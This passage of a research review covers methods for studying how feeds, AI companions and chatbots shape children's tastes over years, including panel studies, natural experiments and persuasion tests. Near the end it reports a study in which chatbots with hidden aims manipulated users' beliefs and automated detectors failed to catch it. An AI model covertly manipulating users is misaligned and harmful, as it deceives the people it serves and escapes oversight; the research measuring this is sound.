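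Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, describes a deeper objection from defenders of the cross-lagged model. They point out that many theories, such as cultivation theory, concern lasting differences between people, which random intercepts remove. A girl who has watched two hours of gaming clips a day since she was seven may never depart from her usual level. If the clips shaped her ambitions before the first wave, the random-intercept model will treat the result as a stable difference between her and other children. A within-person effect of zero therefore doesn't show that years of steady exposure had no effect.

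The other model loses useful information when it discards the lasting differences between children, but the cross-lagged model doesn't recover it. Those differences also contain the effects of income, parents and temperament, some of which the cross-lagged model counts as effects of viewing. It is better to start the panel before children get the system. A girl's exposure in the year she opens her first account is then far from its usual level, and researchers have a record of her earlier tastes.

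More waves would also help. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* notes that estimates from small samples can be unstable with fewer than four waves, and most of the panels on children's values and ideals described below have two or three.

### The largest panels measure well-being

The best-known panel studies of young people and social media measure well-being rather than preferences. A child can become less happy and still want the same things, and a feed can shift a child's interest from drawing to gaming without affecting their mood. These studies are still the best guide to what a large panel can detect.

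*Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019) used eight waves of a British household survey, with 12,672 participants aged 10 to 15. The children estimated how many hours they spent on social media on a school day and rated their satisfaction with their lives, friends, family, appearance, school and schoolwork. Because the result could depend on analytical choices, the researchers ran 2,268 versions of the analysis. In the median version, children who used social media more were slightly less satisfied than others (a correlation of −0.13). Within the same child, the median effect of use on satisfaction a year later was −0.05 standard deviations, and the median effect of satisfaction on use a year later was −0.02. In the versions that the researchers considered best, the statistically significant effects of use ranged from −0.04 to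 −0.09 for girls and from −0.05 to −0.07 for boys, with overlapping confidence intervals for the two sexes.

An average across ages could hide a period when children are more sensitive. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) looked for one in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, using data on 17,409 participants aged 10 to 21 from the same household survey. They fitted a random-intercept model with a separate effect for each age and sex. The table shows the change in life satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, one year after a child's use was one step above its expected level. A step is, for example, the difference between "1–3 hours" and "4–6 hours" a day. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

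| Age | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | −0.11 (−0.21 to −0.02) | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.04) |
| 12 | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.07) | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.09) |
| 13 | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.01) | −0.05 (−0.12 to 0.03) |
| 14 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.03) | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) |
| 15 | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.10) | −0.18 (−0.29 to −0.08) |
| 16 | −0.07 (−0.15 to 0.01) | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.10) |
| 19 | −0.16 (−0.25 to −0.07) | −0.16 (−0.26 to −0.07) |

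At the other ages (10, 17, 18 and 20), every interval includes zero. Orben and colleagues suggest that puberty, which girls reach earlier, may explain the windows at 11 to 13 and 14 to 15, and that leaving home may explain the one at 19. They had no data on puberty or leaving home, so they could not test either idea.

Seven of the 22 estimates are significant, while chance alone would produce about one. The exact ages at which the windows start and end are less certain. For girls, the effect is significant at 13 but not at 14, yet the two intervals mostly overlap. The researchers add that reading the estimates as causal requires assuming that no changing influence confounded them, that random intercepts accounted for stable influences, that the answers contained no measurement error, that a year was the right gap between measurements, and that the effects were linear.

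In the United States, Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, followed 11,876 children from the age of 9 or 10 for three years. Parents or other caregivers rated the children's depressive symptoms each year, and the children reported their own hours on social media. The random-intercept model fitted much better than the cross-lagged one and gave these within-person effects, in standard deviations:

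| Interval | Use on later symptoms | Symptoms on later use |
|---|---|---|
| Start to year 1 | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.02) |
| Year 1 to year 2 | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.12) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| Year 2 to year 3 | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.14) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.02) |

Average use was only about seven minutes a day at the start, which may be why no effect appeared in the first year. It later rose to over an hour. Depressive symptoms didn't predict later use, whereas in the British data lower life satisfaction predicted slightly more use. Children's stable levels of use and symptoms were unrelated (−0.01), so comparing heavy users with light ones would have missed the link within individual children, which remained after random intercepts accounted for stable differences between them.

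Nagata and colleagues call the effects of 0.07 and 0.09 medium, using benchmarks for lagged effects in which 0.03 is small and 0.12 is large. By that standard, the effect of −0.12 standard deviations for 12-year-old girls in Britain is large, though Orben and colleagues describe it as small. The benchmarks are low because lagged effects are usually modest after controlling for the previous year's score, so they are a poor guide to how much an effect matters to a child.

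### Panels on values, ideals and aspirations

Research on advertising comes closer to measuring what children want. *Children's advertising exposure, advertised product desire, and materialism* (2014), a study led by Suzanna Opree, surveyed 466 Dutch children aged 8 to 11 twice, a year apart. According to Pacific Standard's *For Children, TV Commercials Are a Catalyst to Materialism*, the children reported how often they watched nine television programmes with especially heavy advertising. They also said how often adverts for toys, games and other products made them think "I want that", and answered 18 questions on materialism, such as whether expensive things made them happy. Children who saw more advertising came to want the products more, and those who wanted the products more became more materialistic. This desire accounted for the whole link between advertising and materialism.

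It is plausible that a value could grow out of many small wants in this way, and the list of programmes measures exposure better than total screen time would. But with only two waves, the researchers could not separate the effect of exposure from stable differences between children. A boy whose parents care a lot about brands may watch more commercial television and become more materialistic anyway. According to Opree, Buijzen and van Reijmersdal, few researchers have followed children over time to study advertising.

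Panel studies of food offer evidence about children's tastes, or at least about what they consume. *Food marketing, eating and health outcomes in children and adults*, a systematic review, describes a survey that followed children aged 10 to 14. Those who saw more adverts for soft drinks drank them more often, even after the analysis allowed for unexplained differences between the children. Another study linked television adverts for cereal to how much sugary cereal pre-school children later ate. Since parents buy the cereal, the result may reflect children's pestering as much as their tastes.

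Two panels reached different results on body ideals, which are a kind of aspiration. Jarman, Marques and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective and indirect relationships between social media use and body satisfaction*, surveyed 1,911 adolescents aged 11 to 16 three times over a year. In their cross-lagged models, adolescents who used social media more later adopted the thin ideal more strongly. Kvardova, Machackova and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Beauty Standards on Social Media*, also ran three waves over a year, starting with 2,500 Czech adolescents of the same ages, but used random intercepts. They asked how often the adolescents and the people they followed posted, shared or liked content about having a good body, and how far the adolescents agreed with statements such as "I want my body to look like theirs".

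Adolescents who were generally more involved with such content held the ideals more strongly (a correlation of 0.47). But when an adolescent's involvement rose above its usual level, the ideals were not significantly stronger six months later (effects of 0.04 and −0.06). There was some sign of selection, because stronger ideals at the second wave predicted more involvement at the third (0.22). However, the first two waves didn't show this pattern, and the result lost significance when the researchers left out control variables such as age and depressive mood.

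Kvardova and colleagues think the choice of statistical model may explain why their results differ from those of Jarman's team. The two studies also measured social media use differently, which could explain the difference too. Reanalysing both datasets with both models would be an easy way to check whether the choice of model matters.

Vranken and colleagues surveyed 1,286 Belgian adolescents, aged 18 on average, three times, four months apart. They tested whether series and posts about women in jobs such as chief executive or police officer would weaken the belief that certain jobs are for men. The within-person links were inconsistent from one wave to the next. Finding such posts useful predicted a stronger or weaker belief later, depending on the extent to which the adolescents knew women in such jobs offline.

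The evidence on aspirations themselves points towards selection. Gehrau, Brüggemann and Handrup (2016), in *Media and Occupational Aspirations*, reanalysed two waves of a German panel and found that adolescents' career aspirations matched the kinds of television programme they watched. Aspirations in the earlier wave strongly predicted both related viewing and aspirations in the later one. A teenager who already wants to be a detective may therefore choose to watch crime series. Because the analysis used only two waves, stable differences between adolescents could explain this result as easily as the one on advertising.

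So the studies that report effects on values and ideals mostly used designs that can produce false effects, while the panels that separated out stable differences between children found few consistent effects. That isn't strong evidence of no effect, because the panels on materialism, body ideals and beliefs about jobs lasted two years at most, and random intercepts would have removed any lasting effect from before they began. None of these panels recorded what a recommender showed the children. If half of the heavy phone users in the Chinese study watched luxury haul videos and half watched chess, any effect of the hauls on materialism would be hard to see in a measure of phone use.

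### Small averages and large individual effects

An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations can mean that every child changes by that amount. It can also mean that one child in ten changes by 0.5 and the rest don't change, or that 55% of children move by 0.5 in one direction and 45% by 0.5 in the other. A standard panel model gives the same average in all three cases, although parents would see the third as a large influence on every child.

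Researchers can look for such differences by naming in advance a group they expect to be more susceptible. *Lower life satisfaction related to materialism in children frequently exposed to advertising* (2012) did so with two waves of data on 466 Dutch children of the same ages as in the advertising study. Unhappy children became more materialistic over the year, but only if they often saw television adverts (CcaM, 2012). They didn't watch more advertising than happy children, so the difference seems to lie in how they responded. An average over all 466 children would have understated their response.

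Researchers can instead estimate an effect for each child separately, but this takes far more than three annual answers. Even 30 weekly answers per child leave a lot of noise. If the true correlation between viewing and later interest were 0.05 for every girl, the estimates for individual girls would still mostly range from about −0.3 to 0.4. Researchers who treated these estimates as accurate would conclude that viewing strongly increased some girls' interest and strongly reduced others', even though the true correlation was the same for all of them. They need to test whether the estimates vary more than chance would produce.

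Researchers cannot assume that the within-person correlation from a random-intercept model describes a typical child. In *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, Hamaker (2024) distinguishes the within-person correlation in a group from the average of the individuals' own correlations. Children whose viewing changes a lot from year to year contribute more to the group's within-person correlation, and they may respond differently from children whose viewing is steadier.

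### Children who leave the study

Panels shrink over the years. If a study starts with 3,000 children and loses 20% of those remaining each year, about 983 are left after five years (3,000 × 0.8⁵). With all 3,000 children, researchers comparing two equal groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.10 standard deviations. With 983, the difference would have to be about 0.18 for the same chance of detection. To finish with 3,000, they would have to recruit about 9,155.

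Losses of this size are common. *Career Future Time Perspectives, Social Media Engagement, and the School-to-Work Transition* (Kreutz, 2026) surveyed 443 pairs of parents and young people and kept 355 for the next wave, a loss of 20%. The Czech panel on body ideals fell from 2,500 to 1,102 in one year. The American study of depressive symptoms lost a smaller share, with answers on social media use from 11,832 children at the start and 10,301 three years later.

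Which children drop out of a study matters more than how many do. Suppose a feed lowers interest in science by 20 points for 200 children out of 1,000 and doesn't affect the rest, so the average loss is 4 points. If half of the affected children drop out and everyone else stays, the average loss among the remaining children is 2.2 points.

There is some evidence that heavy users drop out more often. In the Czech panel, adolescents who were more involved with appearance content were more likely to drop out before the last wave. *Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder‐Symptoms, Social Media Use Intensity* (Boer, Stevens and colleagues, 2019) followed 543 Dutch pupils over three annual waves, and 293 took part in all of them. Most absences occurred because a whole class missed the survey, for instance when a teacher was away. But pupils who used social media intensively at the start were somewhat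 more likely to be missing at the end, although intensity of use explained only about 1% of the variation in dropout.

Researchers can adjust for children who leave the study by using the answers they gave before leaving, or by giving more weight to remaining children who resemble them. Both methods work only if the earlier answers explain why children left. If a girl stops answering because a new interest in gaming takes up her evenings, her earlier answers won't reflect that interest, and researchers will miss the change they most want to record.

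It is therefore worth paying to keep children in the study. The household survey that Orben and colleagues used gave vouchers to 10- to 15-year-olds, entered 16-year-olds in a draw for an iPad and offered £20 to members of households that had missed the previous wave. If better incentives cut the annual loss from 20% to 5%, a panel of 3,000 children would still have about 2,321 after five years.

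### Systems that change during the study

The same household survey also shows how quickly the products under study can change. For years, it asked children about sites "such as Bebo, Facebook or MySpace". The last two of the seven waves that Orben and colleagues analysed in 2022 asked about "any sites or apps" instead. A 12-year-old who reported two hours a day in 2011 was using different products from one who gave the same answer in 2018. The researchers could not include the year of each answer in their main longitudinal model, because too many answers were missing for the model to run with it. Their estimate for each age is therefore an average over whatever social media was like in those years.

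Companies change their recommenders more often than researchers change survey questions, and usually without notice. Suppose a feed lowers children's interest in science by 0.2 standard deviations over two years, then the company changes the ranking and the new version raises it by the same amount. Comparing the first and last survey waves would show no effect, even though both versions had one. Year-long studies of AI companions have the same problem, because a company can replace the language model behind a character without changing the character's name.

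Updates can also look like sensitive ages. If all the children in a panel are nine in 2026, they will all be 13 in 2030. When their tastes start to follow their feeds more closely that year, researchers can't tell whether 13-year-olds are more impressionable or the 2030 feed is more persuasive. They can separate the two by recruiting several age groups at once:

| Age at the start | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
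|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 11 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| 13 | 13 | 15 | 17 |

This panel includes 13-year-olds in all three years. Age is the likelier explanation if the effect at 13 stays the same from 2026 to 2030. If the effect appears at every age in 2030, the update is the likelier cause. The comparison is imperfect because children born four years apart also differ in other ways, such as how early they got a phone.

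Results will stay useful for longer if researchers measure what children see rather than how much time they spend on a named app. For example, a study could estimate how much a child's interest in gaming grows when gaming clips rise from 20% to 40% of her feed. That estimate could still apply to the app's next version, or to another company's feed, if children respond to such clips in the same way. An estimate of TikTok's effect on children between 2026 and 2031, by contrast, will be out of date when it is published. Measuring content requires records of what each child saw, which researchers can collect through data donation or an audit that runs alongside the panel.

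An update can help researchers if a company releases it in one country before others. For a few months, similar children then use different systems for reasons unrelated to their tastes.

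## Natural experiments and studies that take the system away

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that exposes some people and not others in a nearly random way, such as the release of an AI system in one country before another. Natural experiments can cover much longer periods than experiments with volunteers. The best examples come from television, which reached some towns years before others. Its first young viewers are now middle-aged.

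### Comparing places before and after

Suppose a video app launches in region A in 2027 and in region B two years later. Researchers ask 13-year-olds in both regions whether they want to stream games for a living.

| | 2026 | 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (app from 2027) | 10% | 18% | +8 points |
| Region B (no app until 2029) | 8% | 12% | +4 points |

In 2028, A is 6 points ahead of B, but it was already 2 points ahead before the launch. A has risen by 8 points since 2026, but streaming also became more popular in B, which had no app. A method called difference-in-differences allows for both:

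effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before) = (18 − 10) − (12 − 8) = 4 points

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the app, A's share would have risen by the same 4 points as B's. Nobody can observe this, although researchers can check whether the two regions moved together in earlier years. The assumption also depends on whether change is measured in percentage points or in proportion to the starting share. B's share grew by half. If A's share had also grown by half without the app, it would have reached 15%, and the effect would be 3 points.

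Once B has the app as well, any remaining difference in ambitions between A and B shows the effect of two extra years with the app, which may be much smaller than the effect of the app as a whole. In 2040, for example, a 25-year-old in A will have had the app since she was 12, and a 25-year-old in B since she was 14. Using A as the comparison for B's launch in 2029 is also risky, because if the app is still pushing A's share up, subtracting that rise will make the effect in B look too small.

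### Entertainment television in Italy

In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) traced the effects of commercial television in Italy over almost three decades. In the early 1980s, the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a national network, later called Mediaset, largely by taking over local stations. About half of the population could receive it with a good signal in 1985, and 98% could by the end of 1990. Light entertainment and films filled 90% of its airtime, and it had no news programmes until 1991. The public broadcaster, RAI, spent more than half of its airtime on news and education.

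Berlusconi entered politics only months before the 1994 election, with a new party called Forza Italia, so he is unlikely to have placed transmitters in the early 1980s to win votes. But large towns got better signals, and they differ from villages in many other ways. To deal with this, Durante and colleagues, in a 2018 working paper, obtained the position, height and power of all 1,710 transmitters operating in 1985 and used an engineering model to predict the signal in each of about 8,100 municipalities. They also calculated how strong each signal would have been without hills in the way. They held this second figure constant, along with terrain, income and education, so that they could compare nearby places whose reception differed mainly because a ridge blocked the signal to one of them.

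They could not use the four-cell formula because nobody could vote for Forza Italia before 1994. Instead, they checked how the same places had voted in five elections from 1976 to 1992, and found no clear link with the 1985 signal after these adjustments.

Forza Italia's share of the 1994 vote was 0.85 percentage points higher where the Mediaset signal was one standard deviation stronger. The effect stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 points in all five elections up to 2008. By 2013 it had shrunk to 0.2 points, which could be chance. But the same places now gave about 0.5 points more to another populist party, the Five Star Movement. Since almost everyone had Mediaset by 1990, the researchers attribute these differences to roughly three extra years of access.

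In surveys of individual voters, the average effect was larger, at 2.9 points, and came entirely from the youngest and oldest viewers. The effect was 7.8 points for people who had been under 10 in 1985 and 9.8 points for those who had been 55 or over, the two groups that watched the most television. The older viewers became more likely to watch Mediaset's news once it began, and its coverage favoured Berlusconi. The children differed in other ways as adults. The table shows the effect of a signal one standard deviation stronger, with the last two columns in percentage points.

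| Age in 1985 | Numeracy score | Literacy score | Interested in politics | Member of an association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | −16.8 | −12.6 | −14.7 | −10.5 |
| 10–24 | −2.4 | −0.8 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| 25–44 | −2.2 | −1.9 | +2.0 | −3.8 |
| 45–54 | No estimate | No estimate | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| 55 and over | No estimate | No estimate | −3.3 | −6.5 |

Only the estimates for the under-10s are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the one for literacy falls just short of the usual threshold. The loss in numeracy, estimated from a survey of 4,598 adults of all ages, is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is large for a few extra years of television. Among 1.36 million military conscripts born between 1973 and 1978, a stronger signal lowered intelligence test scores by only 0.02 to 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The survey matched people to the signal where they lived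 as adults, so it may have misclassified anyone who had moved. The conscripts were mostly 18, so fewer of them would have left home.

Durante and colleagues think entertainment television made children less skilled and less engaged in civic life, which later made populist language more appealing to them. Their data support an effect on each outcome better than they support this causal chain. The drop in political interest may matter most for research on feeds, because it resembles a lasting taste, appeared only in people who had early access as children, and followed from programmes that had little to do with politics.

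### Sesame Street

Other television had better effects. Kearney and Levine, in *Early Childhood Education by Television*, studied American children who were preschoolers when the educational programme Sesame Street began in 1969. In some areas, the local station broadcast it on UHF, a band with weaker signals, so fewer children there could watch it (*New study finds "Sesame Street" improves school readiness*, 2015). Strong reception made boys 16% less likely, and black children 13.7% less likely, to fall behind the normal school grade for their age. The programme may also have affected how long these children stayed in education and what they earned, but Kearney and Levine could not estimate these effects precisely.

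Sesame Street and Mediaset seem to have moved children's school-related skills in opposite directions. A study that measured only whether a household had television, or how many hours a child watched, would have combined the two effects.

### What carries over to feeds

Some of this design would work for personalised feeds. Companies usually choose release dates for reasons that have nothing to do with a particular child's tastes. Researchers can compare people who were 8, 14 and 30 at the time of a release, as Durante and colleagues did. They can also start decades later, using tests and surveys run for other purposes, so they don't have to keep thousands of children in a panel.

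The design works less well for feeds than for broadcasts. Everyone in range of a transmitter could watch the same Mediaset channels, and the researchers could look up the programmes in old newspapers. A feed shows each child something different, so shifts in opposite directions may cancel out in a region's average. Researchers could apply the formula to the spread or breadth of tastes instead, but they would need donated records to learn which content caused the shifts.

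Apps tend to launch across a whole country at once, and the families who adopt them first choose to. This leaves researchers comparing a few countries that differ in their schools, languages and laws. A platform could avoid this problem by randomly choosing who gets a new feed and keeping the groups separate for years.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Governments can create natural experiments too, by taking a system away from children below a certain age. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, considered ten platforms to be covered, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. Companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026).

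Australia's minimum age rule for social media applies only to adolescents under 16. Those just under 16 are otherwise much like those just over it, so researchers can plot an outcome against age and look for a jump at the 16th birthday, a method called regression discontinuity. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveying 436 adolescents just before the rule began and again about three months later. They estimated that the rule reduced the share using social media every day by 5 percentage points at the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83. Only 87 participants were close enough to 16 to be included in this estimate, and the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 45 points or more.

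The four-cell formula makes the rule look more effective. Daily use fell from 77.7% to 69.3% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80.0% to 88.7% among those aged 16 and over, which gives

(69.3 − 77.7) − (88.7 − 80.0) = −17.1 points

But half of this comes from the rise in use among the older group, which had only 100 members at the start. That half counts as an effect of the rule only if the younger group's use would otherwise have risen just as much. Some under-16s may also have become less willing to admit that they still used the apps.

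Even a precise comparison at 16 would reveal little about tastes that take years to form, because the younger girl can open an account two months later. Children who were 10 when the rule began could go almost six years without an account. Researchers need to compare them with children of the same age in a country without such a rule, because earlier cohorts of Australians grew up with different apps. Barnes and colleagues note that the British government announced a similar limit in June 2026 and that France's National Assembly has passed one for under-15s. If these limits take effect at different times, researchers could study their staggered arrival much as they studied television's.

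### How evasion blurs the comparison

Many Australian children still use the restricted platforms. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares surveys from just before the rule and three months after it. The share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Of those who still had one, 50.2% said the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age, and 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. Children can also watch public videos without an account. In the second survey, 81.5% had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks (EconoTimes, *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*, 2026).

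So few children lost their accounts that even a sizeable effect on them would be hard to detect. If losing an account changed a child's interest in gaming by 0.2 standard deviations, and the rule took accounts from 10.3% of children, the average change across all children would be only about 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 39,000 children in each of two groups, compared with 390 if everyone in one group had lost an account.

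Researchers can estimate the effect on children who lost accounts by dividing the average effect by 0.103. This is valid only if the rule had no effect on anyone else, which is doubtful. The share of children who thought most kids their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who felt that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Children who kept their accounts may have changed their minds about social media too.

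### What the Australian studies measure

The official evaluation follows 4,121 young people, aged 10 to 16 at the start, and their parents for two years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner commenced evaluation of Social Media Minimum Age*. It uses surveys, interviews, smartphone tracking and government records. So far, most children report little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities, and 65.4% say the rule has had no impact on them. But they report using messaging apps and online games more often. A girl who loses TikTok may therefore spend that time in a group chat or on Roblox, which could also shape her tastes.

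Parents have become less reliable informants. The share who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* lists outcomes that include mental health, online risks, digital habits and family relationships, but not tastes or aspirations. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned independent four-wave study that also concentrates on mental health, wellbeing and cognition. Researchers could still add questions about hobbies and hoped-for jobs. But they can't go back to November 2025 to ask what the children liked before the rule, so they would have to reconstruct some of those preferences from donated viewing records.

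### Paying people to stop

In a withdrawal experiment, researchers randomly choose which users will temporarily give up a system. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for a single day. Asking both groups to abstain reduced the risk that more people would drop out of one group than the other, or that participants would answer differently because they knew they were in the treatment group. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from any device.

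| Outcome | Effect of 14 days against one, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the trial | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |

The gap in time spent socialising widened as the trial went on. There was no clear effect on mood or general wellbeing. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without ChatGPT they had asked relatives or colleagues for help. An assistant may therefore reduce contact with other people even if people don't use it for company.

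These effects are small, and participants knew how long they had to abstain, which could have influenced their answers. Only 74% of the one-day group finished the trial, compared with 86% of the 14-day group, but the estimates were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the one-day group (−0.43 standard deviations), but the usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. If adults misjudge their own use this much, a trial with teenagers should not rely on what they report.

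Zhao and colleagues did not measure tastes or aspirations. Researchers could adapt the experiment to measure them by giving teenagers a controlled set of clips before the break, at the end of it and a few months later. They would also have to block phone apps, because a teenager can easily avoid a browser extension.

### Why a few weeks cannot undo years

In the earlier example, an app shifts a child's preference by 0.001 standard deviations a day, but the shifts partly fade, so the total levels off at 0.1. If the child then stops using the app for 14 days, 0.087 remains, so a withdrawal experiment would have to detect a change of 0.013. That would take about 90,000 children in each group. If the shifts don't fade, everything from before the break remains, and the experiment can measure only the 0.014 that the app would have added during those 14 days.

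Influence can also last because of what a child did while under it. In the experiment on X, users kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to. A girl who gave up drawing at 10 because her feed was full of gaming has three years less practice at 13, and her friends may now be people she met through games. Two weeks without the feed will not bring back the friends she used to draw with. When she returns, the platform still has her viewing history and can resume recommendations based on it.

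A short break may exaggerate some effects. In the first week, a teenager might be bored, feel left out or enjoy the novelty of going without the system, but these reactions wouldn't show how she would have developed over five years without it.

Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while daily time on AI made no difference. This fits the idea that influence builds up over years. But participants chose when to open their accounts, so early adopters may differ from later ones in many ways.

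To study the early years themselves, researchers could randomise when children start. They could recruit families who are unsure when to allow a first account, then ask half to wait until age 12 and the rest to allow it at 10. By 12, the groups would differ by up to two years of exposure. Researchers could then see whether any gap in tastes closes once everyone has an account. Some children in the waiting group would start early anyway, so the difference in exposure would be smaller than planned.

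### Friends who keep using it

A boy who gives up TikTok for a study still picks up jokes and tastes from classmates who use it. This spillover makes users and non-users more alike, which can hide much of the feed's effect.

Suppose that using a feed raises a child's interest in gaming by 0.2 standard deviations, and that having classmates who use it adds 0.1 if all of them do, or 0.05 if half do. If researchers remove the feed from half of each class, users end up at 0.25 and non-users at 0.05, a difference of 0.2. If they remove it from some whole classes and leave it in others, the difference is 0.3, which is the full effect of the feed on a class.

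Randomising whole classes takes more children, because classmates tend to resemble each other. If a class has 25 pupils and 5% of the variation in interest lies between classes, the sample must be 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 times as large. To detect an effect of 0.2, researchers would need about 860 pupils (35 classes) in each group instead of 390. They could also remove the feed from everyone in some classes, half the pupils in others and nobody in the rest, which would show how much of the effect comes from friends.

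In Italy, the signal reached or missed whole municipalities, so local friends mostly had the same access. Australia's rule covers everyone in a class of 13-year-olds, but two years later some of them will be 15 and others 16. The 16-year-olds can show clips to their younger classmates, which would shrink any jump at the 16th birthday. Older siblings can do the same at any age.

### The ethics of randomising children

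Barnes and colleagues consider it neither feasible nor appropriate to randomise a national age limit. Smaller trials are possible, but some are much easier to justify than others. Asking a 14-year-old to stop using an AI companion for two weeks is similar to what some parents already do, although it could be hard on a lonely child who confides in it every evening. It is harder to defend giving a companion to a 10-year-old who has never used one to see whether her ambitions change, because leaving the study would not undo any change.

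Random assignment is easiest to defend when nobody knows which group will be better off. This is arguably true of most feeds, since there is little evidence on their long-term effects. Supporters of trials can add that children are already part of uncontrolled experiments. Companies change feeds for millions of them without asking permission, and Australia applied its social media age limit to all under-16s at once, which left no comparison group of the same age. But researchers still need permission, and they have a particular duty to children too young to judge the risks.

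Consent is complicated even in a survey. Barnes and colleagues obtained a parent's consent before asking the adolescent, and they did not tell parents if their child declined. They paid each participant A$20 for their time, an amount meant not to pressure anyone into taking part. Zhao and colleagues paid adults $80 for completing the 14 days without AI. A 13-year-old might find $80 hard to refuse, and the payment would give her a reason to hide lapses. In a trial with whole classes, removing a feed would also affect the social lives of pupils whose families had not agreed to take part.

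The Australian rule may make it harder to recruit teenagers. O'Dea, McKenzie and Torok (2026), in *How Australia's social media minimum age law may reshape research recruitment*, expect researchers to lose access to many 13- to 15-year-olds they used to reach through social media, and to depend more on gatekeepers. They warn that this could reduce participants' privacy and diversity. Fewer than half of the Australian parents whose child had used an AI companion knew about it, so a study that recruits through parents could easily miss children who keep their use secret.

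## What short persuasion tests measure and what they miss

Most experiments on whether AI changes people's minds measure how far a single conversation moves an attitude, because researchers can easily randomise adults for half an hour but can rarely randomise children for years. Even a rigorous experiment of this kind can reveal little about a girl who talks to an AI companion every evening from the age of 10.

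### The standard test

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can interest teenagers in a coding club. Each teenager rates, from 0 to 100, how much they would like to join. The researchers then randomly pick half of them to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for the club. The other half, the control group, talk to the same chatbot about holidays. Afterwards, everyone rates the club again. If the average rises from 50 to 62 among those who heard the arguments and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the effect is 12 − 2, or 10 points.

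The control group has a neutral chat so that researchers can account for the effect of simply using a chatbot. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how language models influence users' views on policy proposals, had a quarter of its participants chat about travel. Half of its twelve policy topics concerned how people and chatbots interact, so talking to a chatbot about anything might have changed participants' views on them.

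The first rating makes the test far more sensitive. In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, ratings before and after correlated at 0.94. Researchers can use the first rating to predict most of the second, then look for the effect in the part they can't predict. This cuts the number of participants they need by about 88% (0.94² = 0.88). The reduction shrinks as the time between ratings grows and the correlation falls. At a correlation of 0.5, it is only 25%.

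### How developers and researchers use it

AI developers and government institutes use these tests to track how persuasive new models are. In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that leading models were approaching human-level persuasiveness on emerging policy topics (cited in Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 2026). Other researchers use the same design to test safeguards. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compared people who read a warning before the conversation with people who didn't.

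Having software read the conversations and flag manipulation doesn't yet work as a substitute for measuring people's beliefs, though it would cost less. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 British and American adults ask a chatbot for everyday advice. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making risky investments seem wise. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation. Four automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models' direct predictions of the shift did better, but they correlated with the real shifts at only 0.3 to 0.5.

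A much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. It comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

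| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

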